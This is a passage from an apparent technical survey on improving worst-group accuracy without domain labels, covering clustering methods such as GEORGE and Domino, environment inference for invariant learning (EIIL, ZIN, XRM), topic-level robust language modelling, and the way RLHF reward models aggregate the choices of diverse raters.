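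$$\mathrm{TV}=1-\min(\text{precision},\text{recall}).$$

The next table applies this formula to GEORGE's clusters. The best-matching cluster had at least the listed precision and recall on the training data in every run, except for the 8s (80% of runs) and the histopathology cases (70%).

| Domain | Precision | Recall | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 8 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
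| Landbirds on water | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| ISIC, no patch | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ISIC, histopathology | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| Blond men, ERM features | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Blond men, pretrained features | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

For waterbirds on land, the bound allows the risk on the cluster and the risk on the domain to differ by up to 81 percentage points, so it guarantees almost nothing. Worst-domain accuracy on Waterbirds still rose by 13 points. One reason is that these images make up at least 19% of the cluster, compared with 5% of the waterbird class, so extra weight on the cluster mostly helps. On Waterbirds and CelebA, GEORGE clustered examples by a single number, their position relative to the first model's decision boundary. Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially selects the images that the first model misclassified or nearly misclassified, so on these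 two datasets GEORGE is close to the mistake-based methods.

Low recall is less serious when the algorithm splits a domain into several pure clusters, as it did with the ISIC images without a patch. The risk on the domain then cannot exceed the highest risk among those clusters.

Worst-cluster accuracy usually estimated worst-domain accuracy better than overall accuracy did, but it could be too high or too low. For ERM on Waterbirds it was 76.8%, while the true worst-domain accuracy was 63.3%. On the digits it was 92.3%, below the true 93.9%. This was because the algorithm often found a small cluster of 7s written with a crossbar, and the model did worse on these than on any of the ten labelled digits.

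### Training on domains that are partly wrong

Suppose every true domain has an inferred counterpart within distance $\gamma$, and every inferred domain has such a true counterpart. For any model, the highest risk over the inferred domains, $\hat R_{\max}$, then differs from $R_{\max}$ by at most $\gamma$. Let $\hat\theta$ minimise $\hat R_{\max}$ and let $\theta^*$ minimise $R_{\max}$. It follows that

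$$R_{\max}(\hat\theta)\le\hat R_{\max}(\hat\theta)+\gamma\le\hat R_{\max}(\theta^*)+\gamma\le R_{\max}(\theta^*)+2\gamma.$$

With $\gamma=0.2$, training on the inferred domains can thus produce a worst-domain risk up to 0.4 above the lowest possible value.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, build this uncertainty into training. They require a classifier to satisfy a fairness condition for every group, for example that the group's true positive rate is at most a set amount below the overall rate. They prove that a model which satisfies the condition on the noisy groups violates it on the true groups by at most the total variation distance between the true and noisy group distributions. To remove the violation, they require the condition to hold for every distribution within distance $\gamma$ of each noisy group, including the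 true group's distribution.

They tested this on the Adult income data, with three racial groups, and on credit-card defaults in Taiwan, with three levels of education. In both, they changed the group labels of 10% to 50% of people at random. Models that treated the noisy labels as correct violated the conditions on the true groups more as the noise increased. The robust method satisfied them on average at every noise level, but had a higher overall error rate. A second method had a lower error rate than the first. It uses the probability of each true group given each noisy label, which the developer estimates from a separate dataset that contains both.

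The first method requires a value for $\gamma$. Wang and colleagues show that the share of a true group's members with the wrong label is a large enough value, provided that the noisy group is the same size as the true one. If the sizes differ, this share can be too small. Suppose a minority has 100 members in a population of 1,000, and 20% of all labels flip between minority and majority. Then 80 minority members keep their label, but 180 majority members also receive it. The precision is 80/260, or 31%, and the distance is 0.69 rather than 0.2. The racial groups in Adult also differ greatly in size, so the result does not cover the random flips in that test, even though the method did well there.

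A developer who has only clusters doesn't know $\gamma$ and has no dataset with the true domains. Sohoni and colleagues instead assume that each domain has its own normal distribution in a known feature space. Under this assumption, they prove that a version of GEORGE that assigns examples to domains by probability has an excess worst-domain risk that shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ examples, as it would with true labels. In preliminary experiments, however, assigning each example to a single domain worked better than using probabilities.

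### When clusters match the domains that matter

A model's prediction depends only on its features, so if two domains within a class have the same feature distribution, the model has the same risk on both. More generally, an accuracy gap of 30 percentage points requires a total variation distance of at least 0.3 between the two feature distributions. Sohoni and colleagues give the example of two equally large domains on which a model is 90% and 60% accurate, so that 80% of the misclassified examples come from the second domain. Any domain with unusually low accuracy for its class must therefore differ from the rest of the class in its feature distribution.

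Clustering algorithms group examples by their largest differences, whatever the cause. They are likely to find a domain if its members look clearly different from the rest of their class, as X-rays with drains and lesions with patches do. Otherwise the clusters may reflect handwriting style or the pose of a face. The choice of network also matters. In a comparison on the digits, the features of a simple convolutional network separated the individual digits well, but those of a fully connected network did not.

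Mislabelled examples can also form their own clusters. Sohoni and colleagues report that, with a small modification, GEORGE tolerates wrong labels as long as each class has fewer of them than the smallest domain has examples. Above that level, it becomes hard to tell a real domain from a group of mislabelled examples. They did not test label noise on Waterbirds because its smallest domain is too small.

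### Newer searches in medical images

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, used Domino, a 2022 method for finding subsets with high error rates. Domino combines an image's features $z$ from a separate pretrained network with the classifier's prediction $\hat y$. It fits a mixture model in which the contribution of cluster $S$ is

$$P(S)\,P(z\mid S)\,P(\hat y\mid S)^{\lambda}.$$

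A higher $\lambda$ gives the predictions more influence over the clusters. The original method also uses the class label, but Bissoto and colleagues left it out so that a hospital could apply the method to new images before anyone has confirmed the diagnosis. Measuring the accuracy of a cluster still requires correct diagnoses for some of its images.

The first test of Domino used chest X-rays with two artificial marks, each correlated with the disease, and only one mark was treated as known. Domino found clusters on which the classifier's accuracy matched its accuracy on the hidden groups. The second test used unaltered X-rays, a classifier for enlarged hearts and 15 clusters. The classifier's accuracy was below 60% on some clusters and around 90% on most. No group defined by any of 20 recorded attributes, such as age, sex and other diseases, had such low accuracy. The clusters also did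 not correspond to sex, age or ethnicity. On skin lesions, the clusters corresponded to the lesion's size and colour, but not to the patient's sex.

However, a low-accuracy cluster is not necessarily a useful domain. The most extreme cluster in the skin data contained 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions, and the classifier was right on only 5% of them, so it must have called more than 680 benign lesions malignant. Bissoto and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 50 on this dataset, so Domino may have grouped these images largely because they had the same prediction. When nearly all lesions are benign, accuracy can be very low on a group of images that the classifier calls malignant, even if the images have nothing else in common.

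Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, argue that the cause of a network's errors can be missing from its features, because the network learns to ignore differences in how images were taken. They therefore cluster X-rays by frequency content, meaning how much of the signal lies in coarse structure and how much in fine detail, rather than by those features. They trained classifiers for three conditions on images from one hospital and tested them on images pooled from four collections. AUC varied more between the frequency clusters than between random clusters with the same sizes and class proportions, in some cases almost twice as much.

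Some of this variation could come from differences in equipment and patients between the collections. But Halimi and colleagues also clustered each of the three unfamiliar collections separately, and in almost every case found a cluster with clearly lower AUC. The classifier did worse on images with very unusual frequency profiles in some collections and better in others, so an unusual profile doesn't reliably predict failure. The argument about hidden causes is too strong if it refers to the classifier's final features, because an accuracy gap within a class always leaves a trace in them. But that trace may be too small for a clustering algorithm to detect, in which case frequency clusters could help.

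Other recent work supports looking beyond demographic records. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically relevant failures do not always correspond to the attributes available to developers, and proposes CAPRA, a method for finding subgroups when those records are missing. In mammography, *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found that architectural distortion, in which breast tissue looks pulled out of shape, raised the risk that the model would miss an abnormality, even after accounting for breast density, race and age. Neither race nor density was significantly associated with missed abnormalities, although density did affect false alarms.

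A method can sometimes improve accuracy on a subset without finding it. The correction method in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* never assigns patients to clusters. Without domain labels in the training or validation data, it raised worst-domain accuracy by 6.1 percentage points over ERM's 72.1% on intensive-care records, where race and sex together define the smallest groups. On a registry of heart patients, where ERM already reached 93.3%, the gain was 0.9 points.

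## Coloured digits: inferring environments, and when the inference fails

The methods described so far aim for accuracy on domains present in the training data. Invariant learning aims for a predictor that stays accurate in new domains where the spurious features behave differently. It compares several labelled domains, called environments, and keeps only the features that have the same relation to the class in all of them. When there are no domain labels, several methods infer the domains first.

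### A predictor that is optimal in every domain

Let $\Phi(x)$ be the representation that a model computes from an input. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, state the condition it should satisfy for every value $h$ and every two domains $e_1$ and $e_2$:

$$\mathbb{E}[y\mid\Phi(x)=h,e_1]=\mathbb{E}[y\mid\Phi(x)=h,e_2].$$

A representation that is the same for every input can satisfy this and still be useless, so training must also keep the average loss low.

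The standard test is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. A random 25% of the class labels are flipped, and every image is coloured red or green. Colour agrees with the recorded class in 80% of the images in one training domain and 90% in the other, but in only 10% in the test domain. A perfect shape classifier would agree with the recorded class in 75% of the images in every domain. On the pooled training data, colour is right 85% of the time, so ERM learns colour and fails on the test domain.

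Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, turns the condition into a penalty. With $R_e$ the risk in domain $e$, the practical version minimises

$$\sum_{e}\Big(R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_{w}R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\rVert_{w=1}\Big).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the model's output as log-odds, and $w$ is a number that multiplies it. If a different $w$ would lower the loss in some domain, the gradient there is not zero. Suppose a model gives 85% probability to the class indicated by the colour. It is underconfident in the domain with 90% agreement, where the gradient is −0.087, and overconfident in the domain with 80% agreement, where the gradient is +0.087. On the pooled data the gradient is zero, so the penalty reveals the model's reliance on colour only if the domains are separate. A model that gives 75% probability to the class indicated by the shape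 has a gradient of zero in both domains.

### Looking for the split that most violates invariance

The method of Creager and colleagues, EIIL, replaces the missing labels in three steps:

1. Train a reference model with ERM and keep it fixed.
2. Give each training example $i$ a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to each of two domains. Adjust these probabilities by gradient ascent until the IRM penalty of the reference model is as large as possible, with $\frac1N\sum_i q_i(e)\,\ell(\Phi(x_i),y_i)$ as the risk in domain $e$.
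3. Train a new model from scratch on the inferred domains, with IRM or group DRO.

If the reference model relies only on colour, the images whose colour agrees with their class go into one domain and the rest into the other. Creager and colleagues prove that no split violates the condition more. Colour then predicts the class correctly for every image in one domain and for none in the other, a much larger difference than 80% against 90%. Shape predicts it correctly 75% of the time in both domains.

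Splitting the images by class, with one class in each domain, also violates the condition as much as possible, and then no feature is invariant. Step 2 does not select this split because, in this example, colour agrees with the label for 85% of the images in each class, which makes the gradient penalty zero.

On Colored MNIST, EIIL had a test accuracy of 68.4%, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the true domain labels and 13.8% for ERM. Its 2.9-point lead over IRM is small given the reported uncertainty of two to three points in each figure. On Waterbirds, EIIL with group DRO in the third step raised worst-domain accuracy from ERM's 60.3% to 78.7%, while average accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 96.9%. Group DRO with true domain labels reached a worst-domain accuracy of 84.6%. Like JTT, EIIL worked better on Waterbirds when the first model had not finished training.

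A third test used census records in which race and sex predicted income in the training data, but the correlation was reversed in the test data. EIIL was 78.8% accurate, ERM 31.1%, and ARL, which uses an adversary to reweight examples, 61.3%. ARL's ambiguity set is better suited to changes in group proportions than to such a reversal.

EIIL depends heavily on its reference model. Creager and colleagues showed this by varying the share of random class labels in Colored MNIST. With more than 20% random labels, ERM learned colour, and EIIL did at least as well as IRM with true domain labels. With less than 10%, shape predicted the class better than colour did, so ERM learned shape and did well by itself. EIIL then split the data by shape and failed. With a hand-made reference model that used only colour, EIIL did well at every noise level. EIIL therefore needs a reference model that relies on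 the feature the developer wants to discard, which is hard to check without knowing what that feature is.

### Two processes that produce the same data

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show with a small example that this difficulty is not specific to EIIL. Two features $X_1$ and $X_2$ and the class $Y$ each take the values 0 and 1, and both classes are equally common. The pooled data have these probabilities:

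| Which features equal $Y$ | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.6375 |
| Only $X_1$ | 0.1125 |
| Only $X_2$ | 0.2125 |
| Neither | 0.0375 |

At least two processes could have produced the pooled data, half of which comes from each domain. In process A, a fair coin determines $X_1$, and $Y$ equals $X_1$ with probability 0.75. $X_2$ then equals $Y$ with probability 0.8 in one domain and 0.9 in the other. In process B, a fair coin determines $X_2$, and $Y$ equals $X_2$ with probability 0.85. $X_1$ then equals $Y$ with probability 0.8 in one domain and 0.7 in the other. In both processes, the pooled probability that both features equal $Y$ is 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375. The probabilities that only $X_1$, only $X_2$ or neither equals $Y$ also match.

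The stable feature is $X_1$ in process A and $X_2$ in process B. The next table gives the error of predicting $Y$ from one feature alone. In the new domain, the unstable feature equals $Y$ only 10% of the time.

| Domain | A, using $X_1$ | A, using $X_2$ | B, using $X_1$ | B, using $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training domain | 25% | 20% | 20% | 15% |
| Second training domain | 25% | 10% | 30% | 15% |
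| New domain | 25% | 90% | 90% | 15% |

Over the two training domains, $X_2$ has the lower worst error in both processes, 20% against 25% in A and 15% against 30% in B. A developer who cares only about those domains can therefore choose $X_2$ without knowing which process produced the data, but still cannot determine its $R_{\max}$, because at $\alpha=0.5$ the pooled data allow any value from 15% to 30%. For the new domain, the right choice is $X_1$ under A and $X_2$ under B, and no algorithm that uses only the pooled data can choose correctly in both cases. With domain labels, the developer would see which feature has the same error in both training domains.

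Process A describes Colored MNIST, with shape as $X_1$ and colour as $X_2$. Group DRO should therefore learn colour even when given the true domain labels. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) confirms this, reporting a worst-domain test accuracy of 10.1% for Group DRO with these labels.

The first theorem of Lin and colleagues generalises the example. Suppose stable features $X_v$ and spurious features $X_s$ produced the data. Then another process, whose stable features include some of the spurious ones, produces the same joint distribution of inputs and classes. For a single stable feature, the proof writes the joint distribution in a different order:

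$$P(X_s,Y,X_v)=P(X_s)\,P(Y\mid X_s)\,P(X_v\mid Y,X_s).$$

The new process draws $X_s$ first, then $Y$ given $X_s$, then $X_v$ given both. Each draw is a function of the earlier variables and fresh random noise, so this is a valid causal model in which $X_s$ causes $Y$. Dividing the examples into domains by the noise in the last draw changes how $X_v$ relates to $Y$, but not how $X_s$ relates to $Y$.

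The theorem holds even if process B is implausible. People know that a digit's shape, not its colour, makes it a 3, which rules out process B for real digits. But that knowledge comes from outside the dataset, and a method that succeeds without domain labels must contain some equivalent of it. Lin and colleagues ask researchers to state such assumptions explicitly.

### Exchanging shape and colour

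To test this, Lin and colleagues built a second version of Colored MNIST according to process B. Colour agrees with the class in 85% of the images in every domain. Shape agrees with the class in 80% and 70% of the images in the two training domains, and in 10% in the test domain. The pooled training data have the same distribution as in the first version. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

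| Method | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
|---|---|---|
| IRM with true domain labels | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| ERM | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2 | 74.2 |

EIIL learns shape in both versions, and its accuracy falls from 67.2% to 17.8% when shape becomes the unreliable feature. Its training accuracy is about the same in each (72.5% and 74.0%), so a developer would have had no warning. ERM and Learning from Failure mainly learn colour in both versions, although Learning from Failure is designed to prevent this.

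A classifier that uses only shape gets 75% on the first test and 10% on the second, and one that uses only colour gets 10% and 85%. Any mixture of the two that follows both features when they agree has accuracies that add up to between 85% and 95%. The sums in the table are 85.0% for EIIL, 94.6% for ERM and 95.4% for Learning from Failure, which is within chance variation of the upper limit. IRM reaches 151.1% because it uses the domain labels to determine which version it has.

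### Side information about time or place

Since input–class pairs are not enough, Lin and colleagues add a recorded variable $Z$, such as the time or location of a photograph. Their method, ZIN, trains a function $\rho$ that assigns each example to $K$ domains by probabilities that depend only on $Z$. With $R_k$ as the risk weighted by the probabilities for domain $k$, it solves

$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\,\omega_1,\dots,\omega_K}\ R(\omega,\Phi)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_k(\omega,\Phi)-R_k(\omega_k,\Phi)\big].$$

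All domains share the representation $\Phi$ and the classifier $\omega$, while $\omega_k$ is a classifier for domain $k$ alone. The bracket measures how much domain $k$ would gain from its own classifier. The gain is large if $\Phi$ contains a feature whose relation to the class changes between domains, and $\rho$ is chosen to divide the data so that such changes are most visible.

Two conditions determine whether this finds the stable features. Let $H(Y\mid\cdot)$ be the uncertainty about the class, measured as entropy, that remains after observing the listed variables.

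- $H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z))=H(Y\mid X_v)$ for every $\rho$. Once the stable features are known, the side information must add nothing about the class.
- For each spurious feature there is some $\rho$ for which $\rho(Z)$ lowers $H(Y\mid X_s)$ by at least a fixed positive amount.

Lin and colleagues prove that, under some further assumptions, the conditions are sufficient and that ZIN fails if either is violated. Suppose a time stamp separates the two training domains of Colored MNIST. The uncertainty about the class given the shape is 0.811 bits with or without the time, as the first condition requires. Given the colour, knowing the time lowers the uncertainty from 0.610 to 0.595 bits, a small drop that satisfies the second condition.

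The first condition excludes any $Z$ that is the class itself or a direct cause or effect of it. EIIL violates this condition because each example has its own free probability, which can depend on the class. EIIL therefore lacks ZIN's guarantee, though it can still work when its reference model is right. Testing the condition directly would require the stable features, which are unknown, so a developer must instead know how the side information came to be related to the class.

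In a simulation with two periods, a stable feature agreed with the class 90% of the time, and a spurious one agreed 99.9% of the time in the first period and 70% in the second. The lowest accuracy over four test domains was 85.4% for ZIN with time as $Z$, 85.5% for IRM with the true periods, 57.3% for ERM and 16.8% for EIIL. On real house prices, the models trained on houses built between 1900 and 1950 and predicted the prices of later ones. The worst mean squared error was 0.48 for ZIN with the year of construction as $Z$, 0.67 for ERM and 1.39 for EIIL. Giving EIIL the year as well did not help (1.42).

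The choice of side information affects ZIN's accuracy. In a satellite-image task with training images from outside Africa and test images from Africa, ZIN was 66.1% accurate with location as $Z$ but 62.5% with climate. Climate helps determine what grows in a place, which violates the first condition. EIIL reached 64.8% and ERM 58.3%.

On CelebA, the task was to recognise smiling, and gender was the spurious feature. With one annotated attribute as $Z$, ZIN's worst test accuracy was the same as ERM's, about 48%. It rose to 63.5% with four attributes and 67.3% with seven, compared with 75.0% for IRM with gender as the domain label. One of the seven was high cheekbones, a doubtful choice because smiling raises the cheeks. People also had to annotate all seven attributes, which is hardly less work than annotating gender.

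Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) build on this approach in *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts*. They also infer soft domains from side information, but give hard examples within each domain more weight in both the prediction loss and the invariance penalty. In a synthetic test, worst-domain accuracy was 3.2 to 7.9 points higher than when only the prediction loss used these weights. The domains were known in that comparison, so it supports the weighting but does not test the domain inference.

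### Twin networks that copy each other's mistakes

XRM (cross-risk minimisation), a method by Pezeshki and colleagues, needs no side information. It also addresses a practical weakness of EIIL and similar methods, which is that developers usually tune them on validation data with domain labels. In published results that Pezeshki and colleagues collected, EIIL's worst-domain accuracy without those labels drops from 78.7% to 64.5% on Waterbirds and from 77.8% to 41.7% on CelebA.

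XRM works as follows:

1. Divide the training examples at random into two halves, and train one network on each.
2. During training, let each network predict the classes of the half it does not train on. Replace an example's label with the predicted class with a probability that grows with the network's confidence. For two classes this probability is $2p-1$, so a confidence of 90% gives 80% and a confidence of 60% gives 20%.
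3. Continue training both networks on the changed labels, and choose the settings for which the most labels differ from the originals at the end.
4. Put an example in one inferred domain if either network misclassifies it by its original label, and in the other if both are right.

The second step makes both networks rely more on the spurious feature. If the first network classifies a waterbird on land as a landbird with high confidence, the second trains on that image with the label "landbird", which fits the background. The networks therefore increasingly agree, unlike in methods that train several networks to disagree so that they find different features.

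The next table gives the worst-domain accuracy, in per cent, of group DRO trained on the classes alone, on the true domain labels and on XRM's domains (one for each combination of class and inferred domain).

| Dataset | Classes only | True domain labels | XRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3 | 86.5 | 88.1 |
| CelebA | 68.4 | 88.3 | 89.1 |
| MultiNLI | 68.6 | 73.4 | 72.1 |
| CivilComments | 66.6 | 73.8 | 72.2 |
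| Colored MNIST | 9.9 | 10.1 | 69.7 |

XRM beats the true domain labels on Colored MNIST because it separates the images by whether colour agrees with the class. A colour classifier is then wrong on every image in one of the domains, so group DRO favours a classifier that uses shape. On the other four datasets, XRM averages 80.4%, about the same as the true labels. Pezeshki and colleagues' table lists an average of 79.8% for BAM, although they write that the second-best method without any domain labels is JTT, at 58.9%.

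XRM assumes that the feature a network learns fastest is the spurious one. Pezeshki and colleagues, who accept the impossibility result, tested this assumption on versions of Colored MNIST in which either shape or colour was the stable feature. When shape was stable, XRM was 71% accurate and ERM 37%. When colour was stable, XRM was 57% accurate and ERM 85%. In a second pair of versions, shape was the better predictor in the pooled data. XRM was then 82% accurate and ERM 67% when shape was stable, compared with 40% and 75% when colour was. In both pairs, XRM did better than ERM only when the stable feature was shape, which the network learns more slowly than colour.

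These numbers need some caution because XRM's accuracies in the first pair add up to 128%, while a single classifier's accuracies on the two tests can add up to at most 95%. The pooled training data have the same distribution in both versions, so something else must have differed between the runs, perhaps the data used to choose the models.

Wrong class labels are also a risk for XRM, which relies on a network's confident mistakes on examples it has not trained on. Pezeshki and colleagues mention an earlier method that uses such mistakes to detect wrong labels.

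### An assumption about the strength of features

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, prove a similar impossibility result for graphs, such as molecules, and look for the weakest assumptions that avoid it. The first assumption is that every spurious part's relation to the class changes between some of the training domains. The second is that the stable and spurious parts differ in how strongly they are related to the class in every training domain, which the paper explains as a consistent order of strength.

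They write that the second assumption resolves the counter-example of Lin and colleagues, but this seems to be wrong. Both processes satisfy the assumption, because $X_2$ equals the class more often than $X_1$ does in every training domain. In process A, the rates are 80% and 90% for $X_2$, against 75% in both domains for $X_1$. In process B, they are 85% in both domains for $X_2$, against 80% and 70% for $X_1$. The pooled data still cannot distinguish the two processes.

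Their method nevertheless did well in experiments. It trains an assistant model with ERM, separates the graphs it classifies correctly from those it gets wrong, and looks for the part that graphs of the same class share across the two sets. On artificial graphs whose stable part matched the class 80% of the time and whose spurious part matched it 90% of the time, accuracy rose from 51.4% with ERM to 76.4%. When the spurious part matched only 60% of the time, accuracy rose from 77.3% to 84.3%. None of the four combinations tested was another with the stable and spurious percentages swapped, so the experiment did not test the case covered by the impossibility result.

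### When domain labels are not enough either

Even correct domain labels identify the stable features only if the domains differ in the right way. If colour agreed with the class in 85% of the images in both training domains, it would look as stable as shape. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives a similar example in simulation. With two labelled domains, both $X_1$ alone and the pair $X_1,X_2$ appear invariant, and only a third domain rules out the pair.

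Invariant features also need not be the causes of the class. According to *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026), inferring that they are requires two separate assumptions. Without one, an invariant set of features can leave out a cause, and without the other, it can include an effect of the class.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, use a number $\gamma$ to measure how much the domains differ, based on the largest difference between domains in the average value of a spurious feature. In a linear model where these averages shift between domains, the total number of examples needed is proportional to $1/\gamma^2$, so halving $\gamma$ requires four times as much data. A few very different domains can therefore be more useful than many similar ones, provided that their differences cover all the spurious features.

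The search may also be too slow. Zhou and colleagues construct problems with as few as two labelled domains in which an exhaustive search finds the stable direction from a moderate number of examples, but takes exponential time. Any fast algorithm for these problems would also solve a sparse-recovery problem that Zhou and colleagues assume is hard. They do not derive that assumption from established hardness results. The constructed problems are also worst cases, so ordinary datasets may be easier.

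## Language models: unlabelled topics and unlabelled groups of raters

Language models learn from two kinds of data whose domains usually go unrecorded. The training text mixes news, reviews, fiction and other writing, often without labels showing which kind each sentence belongs to. Developers then adjust the model using the choices of many human raters. These raters may disagree, but developers usually pool their choices anonymously.

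### Rare sentences fill the worst tail

A language model gives a probability to every sentence, and the usual loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. Papers often report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word. A perplexity of 32 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among 32 equally likely next words.

Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, report a perplexity of 32 on Yelp restaurant reviews for a model trained only on such reviews. Perplexity rose to 43 when the training mixture was 10% reviews and 90% newswire. Their mixtures always contained the same 500,000 review sentences, so the added news caused the rise. ERM gives most of the probability to news because most of the training sentences are news.

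CVaR over single sentences does not solve this problem. An accurate language model must give rare sentences a low probability, so their losses are high, whereas an accurate classifier can have a low loss on a rare input. Suppose a corpus contains six different sentences, and the rarest, an ungrammatical one, makes up 1% of the text. For any $\alpha$ up to 0.06, the model with the lowest CVaR gives each sentence a probability of one sixth, which is almost 17 times the ungrammatical sentence's true share. In the Yelp experiments, models trained with CVaR over sentences at $\alpha=0.2$ had a perplexity above 80 for every mixture of reviews and news.

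### The worst case over topics

Oren and colleagues therefore take the worst case over topics. They use latent Dirichlet allocation, a method that groups words that tend to occur together, to assign each training sentence to one of ten topics. Let $p_z$ be the share of topic $z$ in the training text and $L_z(\theta)$ the average loss on it. Topic CVaR minimises

$$\max_{q}\ \sum_z q_z L_z(\theta),\qquad q_z\le\frac{p_z}{\alpha},\quad \sum_z q_z=1.$$

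Suppose three topics have shares of 20%, 70% and 10% and average losses of 40, 30 and 60, and $\alpha=0.2$. The third topic has the highest loss, so it gets its maximum weight of 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. The first topic has the next highest loss and gets the remaining 0.5, so the worst-case loss is 50, compared with an average of 35. Because the weights apply to whole topics, an odd sentence now counts only as a small part of its topic.

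The losses need a correction because some topics are harder to predict than others. Suppose the best possible model has a loss of 60 on news and 40 on reviews, and the current model has 62 and 50. News has the higher raw loss, but little improvement is possible there. Topic CVaR instead subtracts a baseline for each topic and compares the excess losses, 2 and 10, so training concentrates on reviews.

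The best possible loss is unknown, so Oren and colleagues estimate it with a bigram model for each topic. These estimates are too high because a bigram model is crude, but an overestimate that is the same for every topic does not change which topic is worst. The method is meant to lower the worst-domain excess loss, which can differ from lowering $R_{\max}$. Excess loss is the more useful measure when some domains are inherently hard, as Sohoni and colleagues suspected of some skin lesions.

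When reviews made up 10% of the training text, topic CVaR's perplexity on reviews was 5.5 points lower than ERM's, which reversed half of the 11-point increase caused by adding news. It did almost as well as a version that used each sentence's true source instead of inferred topics. On TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data, perplexity fell by 4 points. Without the baseline, training focused almost entirely on news and the gains on reviews shrank.

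The choice of $\alpha$ mattered less than in the CelebA experiments. A wrong value made results 2 to 3 points worse, and with 10% reviews every value tested did better than ERM. However, training was unstable at small values, so Oren and colleagues never trained with $\alpha$ below 0.2. At that value, topics that make up 10% of the text can have a weight of at most 50%, so the worst case never covers a test set of only reviews.

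The test also favoured topics, since restaurant reviews and news stories use different words. Even so, topic CVaR did worse than ERM on reviews that mentioned accidents or locations, as news stories often do. It gave higher probabilities than ERM to typical sentences about food and service.

### How a reward model pools its raters

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers fit a reward model $r$, which scores each answer, and train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model,

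$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

and fitting chooses the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

Suppose 70% of raters always prefer answer A and 30% always prefer B. The best fit has $\sigma(r(A)-r(B))=0.7$, so the reward difference is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85. The loss is 0.36 on the majority's choices and 1.20 on the minority's. Training the language model on this reward then widens the difference between the groups. This training usually includes a penalty with strength $\beta$ for moving away from the original model, and the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. If A and B were equally likely at first and $\beta=0.1$, the trained model gives A 99.98% of the time, although only 70% of raters prefer it.

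In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) measured this effect with two simulated groups of raters who had different preferences. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted 66.8% of the first group's choices and 70.4% of the second's. When the first group had ten times as many raters, the figures were 71.6% and 42.0%. Weighted by group size, the average accuracy is about 69% in both cases, so it does not show the drop in accuracy for the smaller group.

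### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the instructions the rater followed or a passing mood. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of pooled choices in which $a$ beats $b$. The Borda count of $a$ is the average of $p(a,b)$ over the alternatives $b$. The three authors prove that rewards fitted to the pooled choices rank answers by Borda count.

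The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model that can give any score to any answer. It also requires that a best fit exists, which a small penalty on large rewards guarantees. Without the penalty, the best fit satisfies

$$\sum_{c\ne a}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big)=\sum_{c\ne a}p(a,c)\qquad\text{for every }a.$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for $a$ against one opponent of each kind, and the right side is the actual number. A higher reward means more predicted wins, so the answer with more actual wins must have the higher reward.

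The Borda count follows the majority when there are only two answers, but may not when there are more. Suppose the example has two more answers, C and D, and the 70% rank the answers A, B, C, D while the 30% rank them B, C, D, A. A wins 70% of its comparisons with each of the others. B wins 30% against A and 100% against C and D, an average of 77%. The fitted reward is therefore higher for B, although 70% of raters prefer A to B. Raters can also gain by misreporting, as is well known for this voting rule. If the 70% falsely ranked B last, B's average would drop to 30% and A would win.

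The Borda count also doesn't reflect how much an answer matters to each rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot and the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose hearing about the grant has a benefit of −1 for each of the 80% of users with high incomes and 50 for each of the other 20%. The average benefit is 9.2, but 80% of the comparisons favour leaving the grant out. The fitted ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if the variation between raters has the same distribution for every answer, is independent across answers and meets a mild further condition. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, however many there are.

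*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the raters' choices without fitting a separate reward model, also follows the Borda count.

### Detecting hidden context

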